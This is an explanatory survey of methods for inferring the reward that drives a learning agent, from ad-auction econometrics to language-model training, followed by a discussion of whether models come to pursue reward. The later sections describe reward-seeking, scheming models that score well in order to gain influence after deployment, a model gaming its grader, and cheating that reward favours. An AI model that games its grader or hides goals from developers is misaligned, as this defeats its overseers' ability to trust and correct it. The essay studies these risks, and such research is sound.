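When Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine an agent's reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that later work mostly assumed the agent had finished learning. Since 2015, economists and computer scientists have developed several methods for agents that are still learning. Some assume only that the learner does reasonably well overall, while others require knowing its exact learning algorithm. All of them try to recover the reward that drives the learning, which for a language model is the training reward and not necessarily the model's own aim.

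### Low regret

Search engines sell advertising space by auction. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bids generally win better positions and more clicks. For each click, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept the position. The search engine sees the bids but doesn't know what a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually estimate this value by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium, but that assumption is hard to believe if advertisers are still learning how to bid.

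*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that advertisers have low regret. An advertiser's regret is how much more it would have earned on average by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight. Many learning algorithms guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero, so the observer doesn't need to know which of them the advertiser uses.

Let *v* be the value of a click. Suppose that switching to some other fixed bid would have changed the average number of clicks by ΔP and the average cost by ΔC. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, no such switch could have gained more than ε, so for every alternative bid

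*v* × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

For example, suppose an advertiser could have made only two other fixed bids. The higher one would have brought four more clicks and cost $8 more. With zero regret, a click must be worth at most $2, because otherwise the extra clicks would have been worth buying. The lower bid would have lost four clicks and saved $5, so a click must be worth at least $1.25. If we allow a regret of $1, the range widens to between $1 and $2.25.

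Some data rule out zero regret. If the lower bid had saved $9, a click would have to be worth at least $2.25 and at most $2, which is impossible. The smallest regret that makes any value possible is $0.50, which gives a value of $2.125. Nekipelov and colleagues similarly chose as their best estimates the values that required the least regret relative to the payoff.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts whose owners changed their bids often. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated values. For almost 30% of the ads in an account, the bids were consistent with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of the best achievable payoff, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. They could not check their estimates because nobody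 outside the companies knew the true values.

The method works while the advertiser is still learning, but it doesn't use the learning as evidence. Regret is averaged over the whole period, so shuffling the rounds would change neither the regret nor the estimated value. The inference is possible because the observer knows the prices, and so knows how much the advertiser paid for extra clicks.

### Bidders whose values are known

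Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on data from 120 people in simulated advertising auctions. The participants competed in groups of five, with one auction every second for 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned each person a value between 21 and 45 coins per click, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Players kept changing their bids until the end, and did so more often as time went on, which doesn't look like equilibrium behavior.

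In auctions with the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the regret method had a typical error of 25.5%. Two methods that assume an equilibrium had errors of 28.9% and 30.6%, and only the second was significantly different from the regret method statistically. Nisan and Noti also ran auctions under a different payment rule, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy whatever others do. Under that rule, the regret method and averaging each player's bids both had an error of 23.4%.

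The method did worst where its assumption failed. Players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, but players with the lowest value earned less than half of what theirs would have. These low-value players bid too much, so the method overestimated their values, by 37% on average under the usual payment rule. Nisan and Noti suggest that they were frustrated at ending up near the bottom and kept trying to win. If so, they wanted something besides coins, and an observer who sees only the bids may mistake a wish to win for a higher value per click.

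Nisan and Noti therefore developed quantal regret, a method that assumes only that people are more likely to act in ways that give them lower regret. The observer calculates how much regret the player would have had under each possible payoff, then averages the payoffs with weights of exp(−λ × regret). Suppose the possible payoffs are 10, 12 and 14, with regrets of 0, 0.5 and 1. If λ is 3, the weights are 1, 0.22 and 0.05, and the estimate is 10.5, whereas choosing the payoff with the least regret would give 10.

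*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) compares this method with others on the two-action games from Selten and Chmura's experiment, which Xie also analysed. Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from how often the players chose each action. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

| Method | Typical error | Estimates within 3 of the true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
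| Equilibrium of players who respond to a small sample of past moves | 2.39 | 85% |
| Standard (Nash) equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Three other methods based on equilibria that allow for human mistakes had errors between 2.59 and 2.82. They were often very close to the truth but occasionally far off. Quantal regret was exact less often but rarely made large errors. The test was fairly easy because the observer knew the other payoffs, which set the scale for measuring the missing one.

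An observer may also be able to predict a learner's choices without determining its payoffs. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019), an agent chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option has a fixed value that the observer doesn't know and a cost that changes from round to round and is visible to everyone. If the agent has little regret and often chooses A when it costs 0.3 more than B, then A must be worth at least about 0.3 more than B. As the costs vary, such choices rule out more combinations of values.

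Alaei and colleagues propose an algorithm that predicts the option that would be best under the largest share of the remaining combinations. They proved that someone who followed its predictions would also have limited regret. The limit is proportional to the agent's own regret, and it grows steeply with the number of options and slowly with the number of rounds. But if the observer underestimates the agent's regret, they may rule out the true values.

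### Two successive policies

An observer who knows how the learner updates its policy can use the order of its behaviour to help infer its reward. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) assumed that the learner first works out the value of each action, meaning the reward for taking that action now plus what it would gain by following its old policy afterwards, with a bonus for staying unpredictable. It then adopts a new policy in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(value/α), where α controls how random the learner remains.

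An observer can run this calculation backwards. The logarithms of the new chances reveal the values of the actions in each state, up to a constant for that state. Subtracting what the learner expected to gain later leaves the immediate reward:

reward = α × ln(new chance of the action) + αγ × expected change of policy in the next state + shaping

Here γ is the discount factor, and the change of policy is the average of ln(old chance/new chance) over the actions the old policy would take. This term is needed because the learner judged its actions as if it would keep using the old policy. The last term is the potential shaping described earlier, which doesn't affect the best policy. An observer who knows α, γ and where each action leads can therefore recover the reward, up to shaping, from a single improvement.

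Watching this kind of learner gives the observer the reward sooner, but no more precisely, than watching a noisy agent that has finished learning and whose noise is known. The formula from Cao and colleagues for that finished agent also determines the reward up to shaping, and the two formulas agree when the old and new policies are the same.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid where the learner's policies were known exactly. The learner began by moving at random and scored −19.7, and one improvement to its policy raised the score to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from that single improvement scored 5.68, the highest possible, so the observer could outperform the learner it had watched.

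They then gave the observer only samples of 1,000 moves from each policy and a wrong value of α, and tried learners that followed other rules.

| Learner | Learner's best score | Score of an agent trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed rule) | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

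The recovered reward was useful even when the assumed rule was wrong, although with Q-learning the new agent did slightly worse than the learner. These scores show only that the reward led to good behaviour on the same grid. Like a reward inferred from a finished policy, it could still be wrong for situations that never came up there.

Predicting what the learner will do next is a harder test. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* (2023) extends the method to several agents learning in the same game, without assuming they have reached an equilibrium. Each agent can use its recovered rewards to predict how the others' policies will change next. If those predictions fail, the observer has reason to doubt the assumed learning rule.

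### Language models with a penalty for drifting

A similar formula applies to language models trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Suppose that training maximises

average reward − β × average of ln(π/π_ref)

where π is the trained model's chance of giving an answer, π_ref is the reference model's chance of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The averages are over the answers the trained model gives.

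When training has found the best balance, shifting a little probability from answer B to answer A can't improve the total. The shift would gain the difference in reward between A and B, but it would also increase the penalty by β times the difference in ln(π/π_ref). These two amounts must be equal. Since this holds for every pair of answers to the same prompt,

reward = β × ln(π/π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

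An observer with both models can calculate the ratio for any answer by comparing the probabilities that the models assign to its words.

Suppose that the reference model chooses A and B equally often, while the trained model chooses A 73% of the time and B 27%. If β is 0.1, the formula gives

reward of A = 0.1 × ln(0.73/0.5) + *c* = 0.04 + *c*

reward of B = 0.1 × ln(0.27/0.5) + *c* = −0.06 + *c*

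A therefore earns about 0.1 more than B. The unknown *c* could be any number, so the rewards might be 0.1 and 0, or 100.1 and 100. Because *c* may differ between prompts, the formula can't show whether a good answer to one prompt earns more than a good answer to another.

If β is unknown, the observer can't determine the size of the gap. A gap of 0.1 with a β of 0.1 gives the same 73% as a gap of 1 with a β of 1. The observer can still tell that A earns more than B. If β is the same for all prompts, the observer can also compare gaps between prompts. If training raised the log-odds of one answer by 2 on one prompt and by 1 on another, the reward gap is twice as large on the first.

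Those comparisons can go wrong if training stops early. Suppose β is 0.1 and the true gap is 0.3 on each of two prompts. A fully trained model would prefer the better answer 95% of the time on both. If the model has reached 95% on one prompt but only 73% on the other, the formula gives gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. The observer would conclude that the gap is three times as large on the first prompt, when the model has only learned that prompt faster.

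A partly trained model with no penalty can even look like a fully trained model with a penalty. The slow learner in the earlier checkpoint example, which had a payoff gap of 1, chose A 73% of the time after 100 updates. A fully trained model with the same gap and a β of 1 also chooses A 73% of the time. A later checkpoint would distinguish them, because the learner without a penalty would keep choosing A more often while the other would stay at 73%.

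The formula recovers only the reward that training balanced against the penalty, which under GRPO is the normalised score. It also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer independently. If a tone of voice became more common only because it tended to accompany correct answers, the formula would still assign a reward to the tone.

### Steps along the gradient

Policy-gradient training changes a model's parameters in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) tried to infer the reward from those changes. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer can measure, such as the distance to a goal, so they only had to find the weights.

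Each step should equal the learning rate multiplied by the gradient of the expected reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is its gradient. The observer therefore looks for the weights that minimise

sum over steps of (actual step − learning rate × feature gradients × weights)²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. The feature gradients describe how slightly adjusting each parameter would change the amount of each feature the agent encounters.

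For example, imagine a robot with two parameters that picks apples and sometimes falls over. Raising the first parameter by one unit would bring 2 more apples and 1 more fall, and raising the second would bring only 1 more fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot raises the first parameter by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. This gives two equations:

0.1 × (2 × apple weight + fall weight) = 0.1

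0.1 × fall weight = −0.1

The fall weight must be −1, so the apple weight is 1. If the learning rate were 0.05, the same step would imply an apple weight of 2 and a fall weight of −2. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can recover only the relative weights, because the learning rate and the reward again appear as a product.

This method also cannot separate features that always occur together. In the original CoinRun levels, the agent reached the coin and the end wall at the same time, so any change in its policy affected both equally. The observer could estimate the sum of the two weights from these changes, but not each weight separately, however many checkpoints were available.

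Ramponi and colleagues tested the method on a grid divided into five areas with different rewards. One learning step was enough to recover the weights when they could estimate the feature gradients accurately, but they needed several steps when the estimates were noisier. The method also worked for three learners that didn't follow the assumed rule, including one that used Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed to recover the reward of the policy-gradient learner.

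Ramponi and colleagues' method found useful rewards in both simulated robot tasks, though an agent trained on one of those rewards learned more slowly than the original agent. The older method failed on one task. The comparison was not quite even, because Ramponi and colleagues gave their method a short list of relevant features, while the older one had to represent the reward with a neural network.

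A different optimiser could still mislead the observer. Common optimisers for neural networks partly even out step sizes across parameters. Suppose the robot's true weights were 3 for apples and −1 for falls. Its gradient would then be 5 for the first parameter and −1 for the second, but an optimiser that always took steps of 0.1 would produce exactly the changes in the example. The observer would infer an apple weight of 1 instead of 3.

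### Learners observed only through their actions

Developers can read a model's parameters directly, but someone watching a robot or an animal has to infer the policy from its actions. That takes many observations, and the policy changes while the observer is collecting them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive episodes into bundles and trains one copy of the learner's policy on each bundle. The differences between successive copies serve as estimates of the learner's steps. Larger bundles provide more data for each copy but mix more versions of the learner's policy.

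Sivakumar and colleagues also represented the reward with a small neural network, so the observer didn't have to choose features in advance. They tested this on a 7-by-7 grid, with 5,000 episodes in bundles of 15. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the agent trained on the true reward (57.5). The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the reward's rough shape. Estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited.

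The observer needs to know that the learner uses gradient updates and what its learning rate is. The network's structure also mattered. The original agent's network had 16 hidden units. Copies with 8 or 24 units worked equally well, but with 32 the score dropped to 46.9. Copies with an extra layer scored 52.2. A reward recovered this way can therefore depend partly on how the observer models the learner, although these results come from one small grid.

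### Exploration that fades

An agent that doesn't know which option is best has to try several, and how long it keeps trying an option can show how much worse it thought that option was. An agent that has finished learning and always chooses the best option reveals nothing about how bad the others are. Guo and colleagues studied inference from a learning agent in bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with fixed but unknown average rewards. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

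One well-known algorithm tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls clearly below the best one. Early on, it demands a large difference, because averages of a few tries are unreliable. For a run of *T* rounds, after *n* tries of each option, it drops any option that trails the best by at least

2 × √(2 × ln *T* / *n*)

An observer who knows this rule can use the threshold at the moment the agent drops an option as an estimate of the true gap. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the estimates would be as follows.

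| Tries before the agent drops the option | Estimated gap in average reward |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.43 |
| 1,600 | 0.21 |

Guo and colleagues developed a similar estimate for a second algorithm, which keeps trying every option but tries poor ones less and less often. They proved that both estimates approach the true gaps as the run gets longer. In a test based on real and simulated data about 20 ways of charging a battery, the estimates of battery life also improved with longer runs.

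They also proved that, for any observer and any learning algorithm, the error in an option's estimated reward generally can't shrink faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent tried it. A good learner earns more by quickly abandoning very poor options, but this makes their rewards the hardest to estimate.

An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its threshold can identify the gaps only up to a common scale. The observer can still tell, for example, that one option falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

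A wrong assumption about the type of algorithm can make the estimates meaningless. Some agents try options at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commit to whichever did best, so their choices show only which option looked best to them. Suppose such an agent tries three options for the first 464 of 10,000 rounds, or about 155 times each. An observer who assumed the elimination rule would estimate a gap of 0.69 for both rejected options, whatever their real rewards were.

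This agent also has low regret in the long run, so an observer can't identify the gaps in a bandit problem from low regret alone. Low regret was informative in the advertising auctions only because the observer knew the prices.

These results can be applied to language models only by analogy. Guo and colleagues analysed two algorithms that follow a fixed rule for what to try next, and left learners that choose at random as an open problem. A language model picks its answers partly at random, and an answer becomes rarer during training because the updates make it less likely, not because the model has tried it enough times to be confident that it is worse. How quickly the answer disappears therefore depends on the learning speed as well as the reward gap.

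## Being shaped by reward and aiming at reward

These methods all recover the reward that drives an agent's learning. That would be useful to a search engine, because only the advertiser knows what a click is worth. But a company that trains a language model writes the grader and chooses the update rule itself, so applying these methods to its own checkpoints might only recover a number that was already in its code.

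Payoffs in a game change a volunteer's behaviour because the volunteer wants them. A volunteer paid in tokens they thought worthless would have little reason to learn. In training, by contrast, an outside algorithm changes the model's weights according to the score, whether or not the model cares about the score or knows it exists.

So when economists infer the payoffs behind a person's learning, they find out something about what the person wants. Developers may learn nothing new by inferring the reward behind a model's learning. How far this argument holds depends on whether people want the payoffs they learn from, how much developers know about their own graders, and whether models come to aim at the score.

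### What players want and what developers know

The idea that people want the payoffs they learn from is an assumption. Roth and Erev's rule strengthens whatever action brought a payoff, whether or not the player wanted that payoff. Xie's estimated utilities are likewise the numbers that best fit how people's choices changed. If a gambler keeps playing a slot machine out of habit after it has stopped being fun, either model could represent this as a strong preference for slot machines. Still, volunteers who play for money for an hour have usually seen what each outcome pays, and most want the money. We have no comparable reason to assume that an AI model wants its training reward.

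Developers don't always know everything their training rewards. If a program checks the answers, they know exactly what it rewards. If the grader is a second model, they can compute the score of any particular answer, but they can't list everything that raises scores. Reflection AI wrote its own grader for factual questions but did not foresee that its model would exploit how the grader judged confidence.

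Checkpoints can help find such surprises. If a model's answers become more flattering over a run, the developers may suspect that the grader gives flattery higher scores. They can then use the training logs to compare the scores of flattering and plain answers to the same prompts. This is much easier than inverse reinforcement learning, though someone first has to think to look for flattery. Outsiders who have neither the logs nor the grader would still learn something from recovering the reward.

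Someone who knows the training process can also reason from it to the objective. Brown and Young did this with their maze agents by giving them different sequences of training tasks and testing them in over 250 new environments. They found that salient features helped drive the agents' behavior in those environments. Knowing the training reward alone would not have been enough to predict this, since a conspicuous feature and an inconspicuous one can lead to exactly the same reward.

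### Turner's argument

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and some researchers concluded that a capable enough agent would try to seize control of the source of its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner imagined a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. If the robot worked out what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more inclined to press it in future. But it would have no obvious reason to want that, because its training has only strengthened thoughts about rubbish. On this view, reward shapes the agent, and whether the agent comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

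The argument shows that a model need not seek reward, but a model still could. If the robot had ever thought about the button, and the thought had helped it earn a press, training would have strengthened that thought too. This matters more for language models than for the robot, because they are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins.

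Some models do think about what will be rewarded. OpenAI examined a model's written reasoning at the end of a reinforcement-learning run aimed at improving its capabilities. In some scenarios, the reasoning contained elaborate "metagaming", meaning speculation about evaluation and what would earn reward, which made it hard to tell even whether the model believed it was in training. Such speculation can also be wrong, as when a model correctly recognises an alignment test but mistakenly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction.

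A model can think about its grader without aiming to please it, just as a student can wonder what the examiner wants and still give their own view. Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 to test more directly whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does.

### Different motives, same training data

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a broader account in 2025, the behavioural selection model. They treat a motivation as a description that helps predict a model's choices, without claiming that any part of the network corresponds to it. A motivation gains influence over the model to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training strengthens. If several motivations do this equally well, which of them gain influence depends on other things, such as whether training favours simple patterns.

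Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that could all do about as well as possible in training. A motivation is "fit", in roughly the biological sense, if training preserves and spreads it.

- Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection, or something that leads closely to it. Reward-seekers, which pursue a high score, are the best-known example.
- Schemers have some further goal, and score well because this will give them influence once the developers put the model to use.
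- Kludges are collections of narrower habits that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Suppose a model learns to fix bugs, and the grader runs a set of tests on each fix. A reward-seeker fixes the bug so that the tests will pass. A schemer fixes it because failing would keep it from being deployed. A model with the right habits fixes it because it is disposed to fix bugs. All three produce the same fixes and receive the same scores, so developers couldn't use the training data to tell them apart, however many checkpoints they saved.

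Fitness-seekers can be hard to tell from one another too. One kind wants the highest score for the whole attempt at a task. Another cares only about the "return" on its current action, which is the reward from that point onwards:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

Language models usually receive a single score at the end of an attempt. Without discounting (γ = 1), every action then has the same return as the whole attempt, so a model that seeks return for the whole attempt behaves identically to one that seeks it only for the current action. Redwood Research thinks the second kind may be less dangerous, because taking over the world with one action would be nearly impossible, and a model that cares only about its current action has less reason to cooperate with itself at later steps.

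Developers have to change the situation to distinguish the families. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", where developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected not to be deployed afterwards. A schemer that wanted to be deployed would behave well. But the model may not believe the offer. If developers then trained the model not to misbehave in honest tests, it might learn to distrust the offers, or the training might favour motives that such tests can't detect.

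Researchers have also argued about which family is more likely. According to Redwood Research, a schemer needs extra reasoning that connects the score to its distant goal and checks whether scoring well is still the best plan. If this reasoning never makes a difference during training, it might fade and leave a plain fitness-seeker. Neither the argument about simplicity nor the one about fading is quantitative, but a simple equation shows how quickly selection could act on a motive that scores slightly better or worse than the alternatives.

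### A trait that spreads

In the replicator equation, which also described learning in games, behaviours that do better than average become more common. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs have some trait, such as checking the answer before giving it. Outputs with the trait earn 0.6 on average and the rest earn 0.5. If *x* is the share of outputs with the trait, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.1*x*, and at unit speed

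change in *x* = *x* × (0.6 − average reward) = 0.1 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

At first the share grows by only about a tenth of a percentage point per unit of time, but its log-odds rise by a steady 0.1 per unit. They start at ln(1/99), or about −4.6, so they reach zero after about 46 units, when half of all outputs have the trait. After another 46 units, 99% of outputs have it.

Small disadvantages add up in the same way. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive would occasionally give itself away, and so earn slightly less reward than an honest motive that otherwise leads to the same behaviour. If these slips lowered its reward by an average of 0.01, the scheming motive would shrink from half of the model's motivation to 1% in about 460 units. A schemer that never slipped up during training would not have this disadvantage.

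Now suppose that the grader ignores tone, but 80% of the outputs that check the answer have a formal tone, compared with 20% of the others. Formal and informal outputs that check the answer receive the same reward, so the ratio between them stays at 80 to 20 as checking becomes more common.

| Time | Outputs that check the answer | Outputs with a formal tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 20 | 7% | 24% |
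| 46 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 80% | 68% |
| 92 | 99% | 79% |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the grader rewards formality. The logs would seem to support this, because at time 46 formal outputs score 0.58 on average and informal ones 0.52. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to rewrite some outputs in a different tone, have the grader score them again, and see that the scores didn't change.

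### Hitchhiking in language models

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes this effect with the Price equation, which tracks how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. Animal breeders have long known the effect. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

For a language model, each output gets a weight, equal to its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If a given output always counts as having the trait to the same degree, then

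change in the average trait = covariance of the weight and the trait

In the example, half of the outputs are formal at time 46. Over the next unit of time, formal outputs become about 3% more likely and informal ones about 3% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.03 − 0.5 = 0.015, so formality rises by 1.5 percentage points, although it contributes nothing to the reward. A second term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same output.

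In the paper, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint such as "another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested whether changing a wrong hint would change the model's answer.

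Hints that had been right 10% or 25% of the time had almost no influence by the end of training. When hints had been right 75% or 90% of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in two of three runs at each level. At 50%, this happened in one of three runs. The equation matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.016 on average.

That match is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because the Price equation is true by definition when the trait score is fixed. The close fit mainly confirms that the researchers estimated the probabilities well. They call the equation an accounting tool, and it does not forecast later training. Hint-following is also a doubtful case of hitchhiking, since following a hint that is right 75% of the time earns an average reward of 0.75. It looks more like a task-specific habit that was rewarded. The split between runs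 is also informative, because models trained on the same kind of questions, with the same grader and equally accurate hints, ended up following almost every wrong hint in some runs but not in others.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues studied a two-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and followed 15 of those features over 20 training updates. Features that had accompanied right answers at the start generally became more active, while those that had accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's success rate kept improving afterward, so a researcher who saved only later checkpoints would have missed it.

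### Where the model starts

Under the replicator equation, a rare trait is only at a small disadvantage. If checking the answer had started in 0.1% of outputs instead of 1%, it would have needed 69 units to reach half of them instead of 46. Rarity is a much larger disadvantage under the update that Geodesic analysed, a basic form of policy gradient that also multiplies each action's step by its current probability. With the same rewards and unit speed, a trait that started at 1% would need about 540 units to reach half of outputs, and one that started at 0.1% would need about 5,060.

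Geodesic used this update to study a model that can either solve tasks faithfully or cheat. The model can solve 80% of the tasks, while cheating always works, so faithful attempts earn less on average. When the model started out equally inclined to do either, it learned to cheat. When it rarely cheated at the start, it first learned to solve the tasks faithfully and switched to cheating only much later. In that case, its checkpoints could look reassuring for a long time even though the reward favoured cheating throughout.

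Real training uses a limited number of sampled outputs, so its result depends partly on chance. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some runs happened to cheat early and then learned to cheat. This happened even from starting points where the average update would have led to faithful solutions over the same period.

The reward can only act on motives that produce some of the outputs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration therefore determines which motives the reward can affect. A motive behind one output in a billion would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 million attempts, however well its outputs would have scored.

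Training may also do more than select among tendencies a model already has. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning combines a model's simple skills into new strategies rather than only amplifying them. The study used an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. If the same is true of motives, a complete list of a model's initial tendencies might not include the one that ends up guiding it.

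### Varied training

Reward-seeking may have an advantage over narrower habits, because the question "what will the grader reward?" applies to every task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which each attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or not, so that

expected reward = share of reward-seeking × its average score + remaining share × average score of other attempts

Training changes all of these quantities. If reward-seeking attempts score higher than others, they become more common. But the model also gets better at the task without thinking about reward, which shrinks the advantage of reward-seeking, so reward-seeking has to spread before that advantage disappears.

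A simplified version shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts and scores 0.1 higher than the alternative on every task. Every 20 units of training on a task halves the gap on that task but doesn't change it on other tasks. The tendency to seek reward is shared across all tasks, and its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the current gap. The developers have 100 units of training to divide equally among the tasks.

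| Number of tasks | Training per task | Gap left at the end | Share of reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.003 | 14% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.018 | 54% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.042 | 89% |

With more tasks, the model has less time to learn each one properly, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer. If reward-seeking had started at 0.1%, it would have reached only 45% with four tasks.

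*Physics of RL* finds the same trade-off in a fuller simulation with up to 10,000 environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary where it starts to dominate is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The result held when environments differed, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills.

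The result depends heavily on those conditions. In the simplified version, if ordinary skills transferred perfectly between tasks, the share of reward-seeking would be 14% regardless of the number of tasks. Like reward-seeking, arithmetic and careful reading help with many tasks, but neither involves thinking about a grader. A reward-seeker also needs ordinary skills to act on its guess about what the grader will reward, whereas the toy model lets the two kinds of skill develop separately. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes building small language models in which researchers could measure the score gap, the speed of learning and the transfer between tasks.

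Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and how strongly. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues verified the framework on language models across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They hope that measuring these pressures will let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

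If more varied training does favour reward-seeking in the largest models, developers who add new kinds of tasks to make a model more capable may also change why it does well on the old ones. Its scores on the old tasks would not show the change. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges developers to be clear about whether a training method targets a model's actions or its motivations, and to be modest about how well they can predict the effects on motivations. Higher reward for a behaviour can improve the model's skill at it and strengthen the motive behind it, and a rising success rate alone doesn't show how much of each has happened.

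## Separating beliefs from preferences in experiments on people

A model's behaviour can also change because its beliefs have changed, even if its skills and motives have not. Economists have the same difficulty with people, because the same choice can be explained by what a person wants or by what they expect to happen.

### One offer, many explanations

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers half may value fairness or may fear that the other player will reject anything less. Suppose the proposer has $10 to divide, can offer either $5 or $2, and is sure that the other player will accept $5. Let *p* be the proposer's estimate of the chance that the other player will accept $2. Let *k* be how much an unequal split bothers the proposer, in dollars, so that keeping $8 feels like keeping 8 − *k*. Offering half is then the better choice if

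*p* × (8 − *k*) < 5

A proposer who cares only about money has a *k* of 0 and offers half if *p* is below 62.5%. A proposer who puts *p* at 90% offers half if *k* is above about 2.44. Even if a proposer offered half 100 times, we couldn't tell from those offers which of the two they were.

Researchers often separate beliefs from preferences by making an assumption about one of them. Some assume that players value only money and infer their beliefs, while others assume that players predict each other correctly and infer what they value, according to *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016). *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that the second assumption is awkward when an experiment is meant to find out what types of decision maker there are, because it implies that the participants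 already know.

Researchers can't identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs, a problem for which Castillo, Cross and Freer cite the economist Charles Manski. Inferring beliefs from past moves doesn't solve it, because the researcher has to assume a rule for forming beliefs, such as fictitious play. If the model then predicts badly, either that rule or the theory of choice could be wrong. Manski argued in 2002 and 2004 that researchers should measure beliefs independently. Rutström and Wilcox explain in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (2008) that he wanted these measures to be "strictly exogenous", which here means independent of the choices they are supposed to explain.

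Measuring the proposer's belief would narrow down their motives. If the proposer puts *p* at 90%, money alone can't explain the offer. If the proposer puts it at 40%, money alone can explain the offer, but the proposer may also care about fairness.

### Asking players what they expect

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) asked players for their beliefs before every move, a practice called belief elicitation. In their main experiment, 28 students played this game for 60 rounds, each against the same opponent throughout. The first number is the row player's payoff, and each point was worth 5 cents.

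| | Column plays Green | Column plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Row plays Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Before choosing, each student wrote down the probability that the opponent would play each colour. If *r* was the probability they had given to the colour the opponent then played, they earned

$0.10 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²]

Under this formula, students earn the most on average by reporting what they actually believe. A student who thinks Red has a 70% chance and writes 70% earns 9.1 cents if Red comes up and 5.1 cents if Green does, for an average of 7.9 cents. Writing 100% would earn an average of 7 cents, and writing 50% would earn 7.5 cents whichever color came up. A student who dislikes risk might still prefer the certain 7.5 cents, but Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of this.

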